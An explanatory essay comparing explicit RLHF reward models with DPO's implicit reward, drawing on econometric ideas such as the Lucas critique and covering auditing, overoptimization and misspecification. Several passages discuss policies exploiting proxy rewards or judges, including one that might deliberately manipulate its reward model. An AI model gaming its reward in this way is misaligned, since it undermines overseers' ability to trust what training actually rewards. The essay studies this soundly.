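The analogy is inexact in two ways. First, Lucas's producers adjust when the government changes its rule, so the economist's forecast of their behavior fails. A language model doesn't adjust until someone retrains it, so it may keep behaving the same way after that behavior has become wrong. Second, the preferences in the first row belong to the people who make the decisions. In RLHF, the reward comes from annotators, while the decision rule belongs to a language model. A reward model estimates what the annotators want, and the analogy doesn't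 make that estimate any more accurate.

### What an overseer might ask

An explicit reward model lets an overseer, such as a company's safety team or an outside regulator, test what the training rewards. The overseer can write two answers that differ in one respect, such as whether they flatter the user, and compare their scores. It can do this before any policy exists, and for text that no policy would be likely to write. Leike and colleagues expect a reward model to be easier to interpret and debug than a policy, provided that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. It is plausible that judging is the easier task, but this doesn't necessarily make the network that does the judging easier to interpret. A reward model is usually an adapted language model, so its output is simpler than a policy's, but its internal workings may not be.

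A separate reward model also helps locate faults. If the trained model gives a bad answer, the overseer can score that answer with the reward model. A high score points to a fault in the reward model or the preference data, and a low score suggests that reinforcement learning failed to follow the reward. Leike and colleagues call the latter problem the reward-result gap. They reproduce a comparison from nine Atari games between the learned reward and the game's own score, which shows what the reward should have been. The learned reward tracked the score well in Beamrider and poorly in Breakout. Someone who saw only an agent playing badly couldn't tell whether the reward was wrong or the agent needed more training.

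The overseer might also ask what would happen with a stronger base model. Past behavior is a poor guide because no earlier model had the same abilities. Rawat and Rust describe a similar problem with Denmark's tax on new cars, which has varied so little that records can't show how buyers would respond to a large cut. Economists instead estimated buyers' preferences and used them to calculate the response. Leike and colleagues likewise suggest plugging a more capable agent into the same reward-modeling setup. With DPO, a developer can reuse the preference pairs on the new model, but those pairs compare responses that older models wrote, and the new model may write better responses than either one in a pair. A reward model can at least score the new responses.

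A reward model's scores are useful only if they are accurate, and a stronger model is likely to write things unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution shift is a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy, because a developer can sometimes repair a policy with further training if the reward model is still sound. An inaccurate reward model could skew the training of every later policy that uses it.

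Finally, the overseer might want to know which behavior would change if one criterion counted for more. Suppose that the reward is correctness plus w times brevity, and that a long answer gets 3 for correctness and 0 for brevity, while a short one gets 2 and 1. The long answer's total is 3 and the short one's is 2 + w, so the preferred answer changes from long to short as w rises past 1. The overseer can rescore thousands of stored answers this way and list the prompts on which the preferred answer changes, without training anything. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes how to act on the result without retraining the language model, by sampling several answers and using the scorer to choose among them.

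Most reward models output a single number. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that number has to cover. An overseer who sees only scores of 3 and 2.5 can't tell how much of either is due to brevity. To find out, the developer needs a reward with a separate score for each criterion, as in a rubric, and keeping a separate network doesn't guarantee that.

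### Opening the reward to outsiders

A company could publish its reward model and keep the language model private. It could number each version, and an auditor could run them all on the same response pairs and report which preferences had reversed. Outsiders can already examine the open reward models that some developers release.

Leike and colleagues propose more broadly that developers produce "safety certificates", evidence that would convince a third party to trust a system and could show that it complies with regulations. A certificate might be a score on a secret test held by the third party, evidence from interpretability research or a formal proof. They also argue that a separate reward model lets people decide whether to trust it independently of whether they trust the policy. If the two ideas were combined, an auditor could certify the reward model and then check separately that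 the policy follows it.

Such audits could fill a gap, because commercial RLHF is closed and outsiders can't check whether a trained model reflects what the annotators were supposed to reward. Lambert calls the link from data to behavior "largely unaudited" and points out that developers rarely release the instructions they give annotators. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them. Lambert also co-authored a 2022 public policy paper that proposed "Reward Reports" for reinforcement learning systems.

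A developer that uses DPO could publish its preference data instead of a reward model. That would help, but few developers do so, even among makers of open models, and Lambert notes that contracts with data vendors often restrict publication. The data also shows only which responses annotators preferred, not how a network will extend those preferences to new responses. An auditor can test that directly on a reward model.

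Auditing a reward model is hard to reconcile with other advice from Leike and colleagues, who recommend updating the model with fresh human feedback throughout training because agents learn to exploit a frozen one. An auditor wants the model to stay the same long enough to examine. With continual updates, the auditor would need to repeat the tests each time, because a certificate for one version would be weak evidence about the next.

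An outsider would also need evidence of how the developer used the reward model. The reward model may be only one of several influences on the finished model, as at Amazon, or may affect it only through a teacher model, as in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super.

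## The case that the trained model already contains the reward

A defender of DPO can agree that a reward is useful in all these ways but deny that DPO discards it. After training, the developer has a policy and a reference model, which together give an implicit reward for any response. Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" and supported that claim with a proof.

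### Rewards that no comparison can tell apart

The proof groups rewards into equivalence classes. Two rewards r and r′ are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

Suppose one reward assigns scores of 1 and 3 to two answers to a prompt, and another assigns them 11 and 13. The two rewards can be equivalent even if the second is 4 points lower than the first for every answer to the next prompt, because f can differ between prompts.

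Rafailov and colleagues prove two lemmas about such rewards. First, equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because f(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry model just as β · log Z(x) does. Second, equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) by exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. The sum of these terms, Z(x), changes by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Preference data therefore can't identify the true reward within a class, but RLHF can use any reward in the class, since they all lead to the same policy.

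The theorem is that every class contains a reward with the form of an implicit reward. It requires that beta is positive and that the reference model gives every response some probability above zero. Take any reward r and call its optimal policy π*. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

r(x, y) − β · log Z(x) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The left side differs from r only by a term that depends on the prompt, so it belongs to the same class. The right side is the implicit reward of π*. Each class contains only one such reward, because adding a nonzero f(x) would multiply all of the policy's probabilities by the same factor, and they would no longer sum to 1.

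So implicit rewards can express any preferences that an explicit reward model could express under Bradley-Terry. Considering only implicit rewards just fixes the constant added to the reward for each prompt.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* works through a small example in which an owner can keep or replace an engine. The engine's mileage serves as the prompt and the owner's decision as the response, with beta set to 0.5.

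| Mileage | Decision | True reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.968 | 0.239 |
| Low | Replace | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.032 | −1.261 |
| High | Keep | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.730 | 0.301 |
| High | Replace | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.270 | −0.399 |

The implicit reward has the correct gap between keeping and replacing the engine at each mileage, 1.5 points at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But it is slightly higher for keeping the engine at high mileage than at low mileage, when keeping it is actually worth 0.8 points more at low mileage.

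This happens because the implicit reward measures each response against a baseline, β · log Z(x), which is a kind of average reward for the reference model's responses, with extra weight on the best ones. The baseline is 0.76 at low mileage and −0.10 at high mileage. Likewise, if a language model's answers to two prompts have implicit rewards of 2 and 1, the first answer isn't necessarily better. The reference model may already have answered the second prompt well, which left less room for improvement.

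An explicit reward model has the same problem, since its scores have no common zero either. The zero point for each prompt depends on the network and its training. Some developers shift the scores so that they average zero, or subtract the score of a human-written response. Rafailov and colleagues explain that such baselines make reinforcement learning more stable, and that the implicit reward doesn't need one. But neither baseline shows how good the answers to one prompt are compared with the answers to another.

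An overseer therefore can't use either kind of reward to find the prompts that a model answers worst if the reward was learned only from pairs. Finding those prompts would require other evidence, such as absolute ratings. Either kind can still measure how much one policy improves on another over the same prompts, because the constants cancel.

### The same choice model in different variables

Rawat and Rust describe structural estimation as an attempt to invert a decision rule and infer the preferences behind it. DPO builds that inversion into its loss, so in this respect it resembles structural estimation, even though it trains only a policy and Rawat and Rust treat a decision rule as a reduced-form model.

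Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone would be closer to a reduced-form method, because it copies the responses without assuming anything about why people preferred them. DPO assumes, as RLHF does, that annotators compare hidden scores and that the policy is the best one for those scores, given the reference model and beta. Rafailov and colleagues call their step a change of variables because they write the likelihood of the annotators' choices in terms of a policy instead of a reward. Fitting a circle to a set of points gives the same circle whether the unknown is the radius or the area. Similarly, if both models are flexible enough, the best-fitting reward and the best-fitting policy predict the same preferences.

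Computing the reward still requires the reference model as well as the policy, so a developer who publishes only the final model hasn't published its reward. Later training can also obscure the reward. Olmo 3's thinking model went through reinforcement learning after DPO, so anyone who wanted its DPO reward would need the version saved between the two stages.

The two methods share a choice model, so they also share its errors. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider three equally common types of annotator who judge summaries of different lengths.

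| Type of annotator | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3 percent of comparisons against either alternative. With a reference model that writes all three lengths equally often, DPO favors medium summaries however much data it has. The pairs don't show which type of annotator made each choice, so no method can recover the average reward from them. Shirali and colleagues write that similar conclusions hold for RLHF, so adding an explicit reward model would not solve the problem.

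### Recovering payoffs from observed choices

Economists had already learned to recover payoffs from choice probabilities. In *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, Hotz and Miller (1993) studied how married couples choose between no contraception, temporary contraception and sterilization. A couple's choice depends on both the present and what they expect later, such as the chance of another child and the choices they will then face.

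Economists usually estimated the couples' preferences by guessing them, solving the whole lifetime problem backward from its last period, and comparing the predicted choices with the real ones. They then revised the guess and solved the problem again. This took so much computation that they kept their models very simple and rarely tried alternatives.

Hotz and Miller avoided it by using the choices that couples had already made. Consider the simpler decision of whether to be sterilized now or wait. Assume that each option has a value that is common to all couples in the same situation, plus a random part that varies from couple to couple and that the economist can't see. With the usual assumption about how the random part is distributed,

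log(share who wait / share who are sterilized) = value of waiting − value of sterilization

If 80 percent of couples with two children wait, the difference in value is log 4, or about 1.39. Hotz and Miller proved that economists can also calculate these differences from the shares under other assumptions about the random part.

They first estimate how often couples in each situation make each choice, and how often births follow. Their survey covered only 1975, so they use the choices of older couples to estimate what younger couples would do later. They then use these frequencies to calculate the expected future value of each option, and look for the preferences that best explain the couples' current choices. Sterilization makes this easier because it ends all later decisions about contraception. The value of waiting one more period then depends only on the choice probabilities in the next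 period, rather than on those for the rest of the couple's life.

DPO's inversion is simpler because choosing a whole response to a single prompt involves no later decisions. If 80 percent of annotators prefer A to B, the reward gap is again log 4, and DPO adjusts the policy until the gap between the two implicit rewards is as close to log 4 as possible. The couples' choice probabilities have the same form as RLHF's optimal policy would have if the reference model gave every response the same probability. Beta then corresponds to the spread of the random part. But a language model samples its responses at random, while each person in the economists' models makes a definite choice that, as Rawat and Rust explain, looks random only because outsiders can't see all the reasons for it.

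### Which predictions the constant affects

Hotz and Miller also considered how to predict a person's behavior under a new regime. If the data include someone who already behaves as that person would, an economist can use the other person's choices. Todd and Wolpin similarly used unsubsidized families to predict the effect of a school subsidy. Without such a match in the data, Hotz and Miller wrote, it seems necessary to compute the best decisions under the new regime. That requires knowing the payoffs, which choices don't completely determine.

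Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, ask which predictions are possible when the data don't determine every payoff. Suppose people choose among three options in each of ten situations. There are 30 unknown payoffs, but the choice shares in each situation sum to 1, so they supply only 20 independent facts. One payoff per situation stays undetermined, just as preference data leave one constant per prompt undetermined. Economists say the data identify a prediction if every set of payoffs that fits the data leads to it.

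Earlier work had shown that the data identify behavior after a change that adds a known amount to each payoff, or that multiplies all payoffs by one number and then adds known amounts. The two main changes that a developer might make are of this kind. RLHF's optimal policy chooses among responses as if each had the payoff

r(x, y)/β + log π₀(y | x)

Replacing the reference model π₀ with π₁ adds log[π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] to every payoff. Changing β to β′ multiplies every payoff by β/β′ and adds (1 − β/β′) · log π₀(y | x). The developer can calculate both added terms without knowing the reward.

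| Change | Example in economics | Counterpart in preference training | Do the data identify the new behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add known amounts to payoffs | A fixed tuition subsidy | A new reference model | Yes |
| Rescale all payoffs equally and add known amounts | No common example | A new beta | Yes |
| Remove an option | Ending a welfare program | Blocking a response | Yes |
| Raise one option's payoff by a percentage | A subsidy for a share of the cost of entering a market | Raising the reward of one response by 10 percent | No |

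The last change is a problem because the size of a percentage change depends on where zero is. If two responses score 1 and 2, raising the second score by 10 percent widens the gap from 1 to 1.2. If they score 11 and 12, which would fit the same preference data, the gap widens to 2.2. An explicit reward model would produce a definite result, but that result would depend on an arbitrary zero point.

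Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how this can matter in a model of American farmland. Scott's original model set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero, because the data on farmers' choices could not determine them. The later version used land prices to estimate those costs, and the estimates were inconsistent with zero. Both versions predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted effects in opposite directions for higher replanting costs, which a fertilizer tax might cause.

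In dynamic models, the data generally don't identify how behavior would change if situations followed one another differently, such as when demand becomes more volatile, so economists need further assumptions about how payoffs vary. This problem doesn't arise when a language model chooses one complete response to a prompt. Marschak's maxim therefore favors DPO when the developer changes the reference model or beta, because the developer doesn't need to know the missing constant.

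### A new reference model and a new beta

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses and beta is 1. The reward for each is in the second row below.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | log 2 = 0.69 | log 4 = 1.39 |
| Reference × exp(reward) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Optimal policy | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 |
| Policy ÷ reference | 0.526 | 1.053 | 2.105 |
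| Implicit reward | −0.64 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

Dividing the third row by its sum, 1.9, gives the optimal policy. Each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by log 1.9, or 0.64, so the difference in reward between any two responses is the same under both.

Suppose the developer no longer has the original rewards and switches to a new reference model with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying these by the ratios in the fifth row gives 0.105, 0.211 and 1.263, and dividing by their sum gives a new optimal policy of 0.067, 0.133 and 0.8. A developer with the explicit reward would get the same policy by multiplying the new probabilities by 1, 2 and 4, which gives 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4, and dividing by their sum of 3.

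If beta instead falls to 0.5, each reward has twice as much influence, so the developer squares the ratios. With the original reference model, this gives 0.102, 0.245 and 0.653, which again matches the result from the explicit reward.

| Change | Using the explicit reward | Using the implicit reward | Copying the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reference model | 0.067, 0.133, 0.800 | 0.067, 0.133, 0.800 | 0.263, 0.316, 0.421 |
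| Beta of 0.5 | 0.102, 0.245, 0.653 | 0.102, 0.245, 0.653 | 0.263, 0.316, 0.421 |
| Both | 0.019, 0.075, 0.906 | 0.019, 0.075, 0.906 | 0.263, 0.316, 0.421 |

The reduced-form forecast copies the old policy, and it is wrong in every row of the table. After the reference model changes, the copied policy would generate the best response 42 percent of the time instead of 80 percent.

A real language model has too many possible responses for anyone to list them all and do this sum. The developer would have to use the implicit reward as a score in a new round of training, and how well that works can only be found by testing.

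The example also relies on two assumptions. The first is that the policy network can represent the optimal policy. If it can't, its ratios to the reference model no longer give the true reward differences, and RLHF and DPO can produce different policies. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs one case in which RLHF does better and another in which DPO does.

The second assumption is that the preference data cover the responses that matter. Hotz and Miller needed observations from every situation a couple might reach. Similarly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that comparisons determine reward differences only for the responses they cover. A new reference model may often write responses that the old one almost never wrote and that no annotator compared. An explicit reward model and a DPO policy will each assign those responses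 a reward, but they may extrapolate differently even if they agree on every pair in the data.

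## The case that a learned reward model is not invariant either

The argument for a separate reward model assumes that people's preferences stay the same when circumstances change. But a developer has only a network fitted to people's choices among particular responses, which earlier models usually wrote. RLHF then trains the policy to write different responses, and the network's scores may not reflect people's preferences among those.

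The Lucas critique also applies to the reward model. A developer estimates how features of a response relate to its quality, then uses the estimate to choose a policy whose responses have different features. The estimate can fail even if nobody's preferences have changed, just as parameters that some economic models treated as fixed shifted when the Federal Reserve changed its behavior.

Suppose the quality of an answer is 6L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words. The reference model writes only answers of 100 and 200 words, and the reward model extrapolates linearly from the difference in their quality.

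| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Learned score | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 20 |

The reward model ranks every pair in its training data correctly. But when a policy learns to write 600-word answers, the reward model scores them at 20 even though they are worth nothing.

### Over-optimization in RLHF

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far they could optimize a policy against a learned reward before quality fell. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and scored the results with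 both the proxy and gold models.

The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, this curve fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning:

gain in gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and its data. The gain is largest where log d = a/b − 1. With invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the peak is at log d = 2, where d is about 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55.

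| KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1.09 |
| 55 | 1.48 |
| 148 | 1.22 |
| 403 | 0 |

With larger proxies, a stayed about the same and b fell. In the example, lowering b to 0.18 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 106 and raises the gain there to 1.86.

Gao and colleagues found a similar decline with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Here the curve was d · (a − b · d). They chose this form using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

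Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is quality plus independent, normally distributed error, a response that scores above average is expected to exceed average quality by only a fraction of that margin. The fraction is the variance of quality divided by the total variance, the same formula that Lucas's producer uses to interpret a price rise. With equal variances, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than average, so expected quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, and they also use answer length as their example.

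One of their results supports keeping a separate reward model. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the more capable policy did not exploit the proxy more. However, they tried only these two sizes, and they warn that the pattern might not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model. Their gold model may also share errors with the proxies, which would make the experiment understate the problem.

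More recent work asks how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40 percent. Once K exceeds log M by much, moving further from the reference model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimization.

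The theoretical upper limit holds however the developer uses the comparisons, so neither an explicit reward model nor DPO can exceed it. But the proof assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent, so that comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third. A real network can generalize from one response to another. The formula did fit well in experiments with real networks on new prompts, although log M without the square root fitted about as well with the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

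### The same decline without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate network for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, SLiC and IPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards widens. SLiC stops widening the gap at a set size, and IPO penalizes any gap smaller or larger than a set size.

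For each method and model size, they tried seven values of beta, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Most runs with a low beta did best after about a quarter of the training data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The smallest model moved furthest and declined almost at once. The largest declined less, and hardly at all with IPO.

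Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The results are therefore better evidence that win rates rise and then fall as d increases than they are for any exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with another model family and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

They attribute this to the preference pairs leaving most of the policy undetermined. Suppose the reference model writes responses A, B and C equally often. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have equal implicit rewards.

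| Policy | A | B | C | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly judged responses | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Mostly the unjudged response | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.69 |

An explicit reward model trained on these pairs would also have to extrapolate to score C. If it gave C the same score as A and B, the KL penalty would keep RLHF's optimal policy at one third each. If it scored C two points higher and beta were 0.5, the optimal policy would produce C 96 percent of the time. Both methods depend on how a network extrapolates, but in RLHF the developer can check the extrapolated score before training the policy.

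Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) add, in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, that part of the DPO loss acts like a KL penalty only if the current policy wrote the responses. When DPO trains on fixed pairs, this part mainly restrains the policy on responses that the reference model tends to write. In a small example with four possible responses, it could even push the policy in the wrong direction when beta was low.

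*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO on fixed pairs with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the policy's own responses to each prompt. On an unfamiliar test set, DPO with a low beta failed to keep to the required output format, while GRPO kept to it every time, even without a KL penalty. Format is easy to check, so the result may not carry over to qualities that only people can judge. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a broader comparison by Tang and others (2024), in which methods that sample from the current policy over-optimized less than methods that use fixed data. That favors on-policy data, which RLHF and online DPO both use.

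### Accuracy as a guide to usefulness

Developers train a reward model to rank pairs of answers and usually judge it by the share of new pairs it ranks correctly, but their goal is a policy that answers well. Lambert and Calandra call this problem objective mismatch in *The Alignment Ceiling*. They borrow the term from research on agents that learn to predict their environment, where more accurate predictions don't always lead to better decisions.

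The reported accuracy of reward models on new pairs is typically at most 60 to 75 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer a response whose reward is one point higher only 73 percent of the time, so even rankings based on the true reward would often not match their choices. Accuracy in this range therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model is poor.

Perfect accuracy wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose a reward model scores gibberish at −1 and fluent answers between 0.49 and 0.51, always in the right order. It gives a clear signal to a weak policy that often writes gibberish, but almost none to a stronger policy that always writes fluently, because the stronger policy's responses have nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as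 fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

The same reward model can therefore train one policy well and another poorly, even though it ranks both policies' responses correctly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a less accurate reward model sometimes produced a better policy than the true reward, because its scores for the policy's responses were further apart.

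Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a similar dependence in practice. Accuracy on their benchmark predicted well how good a reward model was at choosing among several sampled responses. It predicted RLHF results less reliably, and those results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. A developer therefore can't choose a reward model for RLHF by benchmark score alone.

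Lambert and Calandra think DPO reduces the mismatch by training the reward and the policy together, but doesn't solve the problems of choosing preference data and evaluating the result. Rafailov and colleagues found that the mismatch persists. The accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the policy's win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

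### One score for people who disagree

The failures described so far occur on responses that differ from the reward model's training data. When annotators disagree, the model's ranking of responses within that data can also depend on how often each response appears. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
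| Reward for the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward and beats response 1 in 50.2 percent of their comparisons. But response 1 beats response 3 57 percent of the time, while response 2 does so only 52 percent of the time. DPO ranks responses by how often they win against the other responses in the dataset, which is called the Borda count. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common, response 2 ranks first when response 3 makes up 2 percent of the data, but response 1 ranks first when response 3 makes up 4 percent.

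As with the summaries of different lengths, neither more data nor an explicit reward model would help. A reward fitted to such pairs would change if the mix of responses changed, even though every annotator's preferences stayed the same, so it isn't structural with respect to that change under the Cowles economists' definition.

A reward model's ranking can also depend on how many responses annotators choose from. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on choices between one response by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4. Most annotators preferred GPT-4, and the reward model scored GPT-4's responses higher. When annotators instead chose from one response by GPT-3.5 and three by GPT-4, the reward model scored GPT-3.5 higher, even though most annotators still preferred GPT-4.

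GPT-4's three similar responses split the vote. If 60 percent of people prefer GPT-4's style, each of the three gets 20 percent of the choices and GPT-3.5's response gets 40 percent. The usual choice model assumes that the ratio between two options' shares doesn't depend on the other options, so it gives GPT-3.5 a reward lead of log 2, or 0.69. With pairs, GPT-4 would have led by log 1.5, or 0.41. Xu and colleagues note that the flaw isn't pronounced in ordinary RLHF, which uses pairs. Still, a developer who changes the format of the questions may learn a different reward from the same people's choices.

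### Refitting, ensembles and limits on drift

Developers can follow Leike and colleagues' advice to keep updating the reward model by refitting it in rounds, each time using judgments of the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit by assuming that a and b stay constant and that the distances from each round add up. Dividing a distance d into k rounds then adds b · d · log k to the gain. At the peak in the earlier example, four rounds would add about 2.05 to the original 1.48.

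Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a gold model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive, although some over-optimization remained. Improvements slowed after the third round.

Training on the pairs from all rounds together worked best, though part of that advantage may come from having more data. Using only the latest pairs, without increasing their number, also prevented the collapse, so fresh responses help even without more data. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the reference model, because policies that had already over-optimized rarely recovered.

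Online DPO refits the implicit reward, so refitting doesn't require an explicit reward model. Nguyen and colleagues describe online DPO as requiring an explicit reward model, but Apertus 1.5 uses a judge instead. If the judge stays fixed, the policy may learn to exploit the judge's errors as it would exploit a reward model's.

Another remedy is an ensemble, which combines several reward models by taking their average score or, more cautiously, their lowest. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores was not clearly better than using the latest model alone. When each had 160 million, both the average and the lowest score came close to the results from pooling all the data. An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. If they all learned from data in which longer answers were better, they may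 all overrate a 600-word answer.

Of the three remedies, ensembles depend most on explicit reward models. A developer could combine implicit rewards from several DPO runs, but would have to train a policy for each run and then another on the combined score, losing much of DPO's simplicity.

Developers can limit drift with either method. In RLHF, they can raise the KL penalty or stop early. Gao and colleagues found that the two had much the same effect, since the penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. In DPO, developers can raise beta, but Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same beta. Nguyen and colleagues instead give more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to generate, and cap the weights so that a few pairs don't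 dominate. This reduced over-optimization without a reward model or new responses, especially at low beta, but it can't supply judgments of responses that nobody has compared.

Developers also need to know when a policy has drifted too far. They can't rely on the proxy score for this, because it keeps rising after quality has started to fall. In DPO, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward reliably tracks quality. With either method, developers have to get fresh judgments of the policy's current outputs.

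## When the two methods stop giving the same result

Neither assumption behind the equivalence of RLHF and DPO holds exactly for a real language model. It can't always represent the optimal policy, because changing its weights to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. It also learns from a limited number of pairs, which leave out most of the responses it could write.

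### When no policy matches the true reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what DPO does when no setting of the weights gives an implicit reward that matches the true one. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. With unlimited data and exact training, DPO chooses the implicit reward that minimizes the sum, over every pair of responses i and j, of

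n(i, j) · KL(true choice probabilities ‖ choice probabilities under the implicit reward)

where n(i, j) is how often annotators compared i with j. If some policy matches the true reward, it makes every term zero, and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO has to misjudge some pairs, and it settles on a compromise that favors accuracy on the most common ones.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable number θ. The probabilities of the three responses are proportional to

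e^θ, e^(−θ), 1

At the start θ is 0, so each response has a probability of one third. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, apart from a shared constant, so no value of θ can reproduce the true rewards.

Suppose nearly all the pairs compare response 1 with response 3. Annotators prefer response 1 in 73 percent of them, and DPO matches this by setting βθ to 1. But that also gives response 2, the best response, an implicit reward of −1, so it becomes the least likely. The table shows the resulting policies when β is 1.

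| Training | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare 1 and 3 | 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare 1 and 2 | −0.5 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.0 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

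In the second row, DPO reverses the annotators' preference for response 2 over response 1 and makes the policy worse than before training. The implicit reward therefore depends on which pairs the developer collects, even though all annotators share the same fixed preferences.

More data wouldn't help, since the example already assumes an unlimited amount. RLHF does better here only because its reward model has learned the true reward. If the reward model had the same restriction as the policy, it would have learned rewards of 1, −1 and 0 from the same pairs, and RLHF would have produced the same bad policy. The result favors RLHF if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can't.

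### A correction to DPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. It gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number, δ, and adds it to the implicit reward in the loss. Without a constraint, these numbers could explain all the preferences by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that the average over the reference model's responses of

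δ(y) · gradient of log π₀(y)

is zero. Adding numbers of this kind to a reward doesn't change which policy RLHF would choose, as long as that policy stays close to the reference model.

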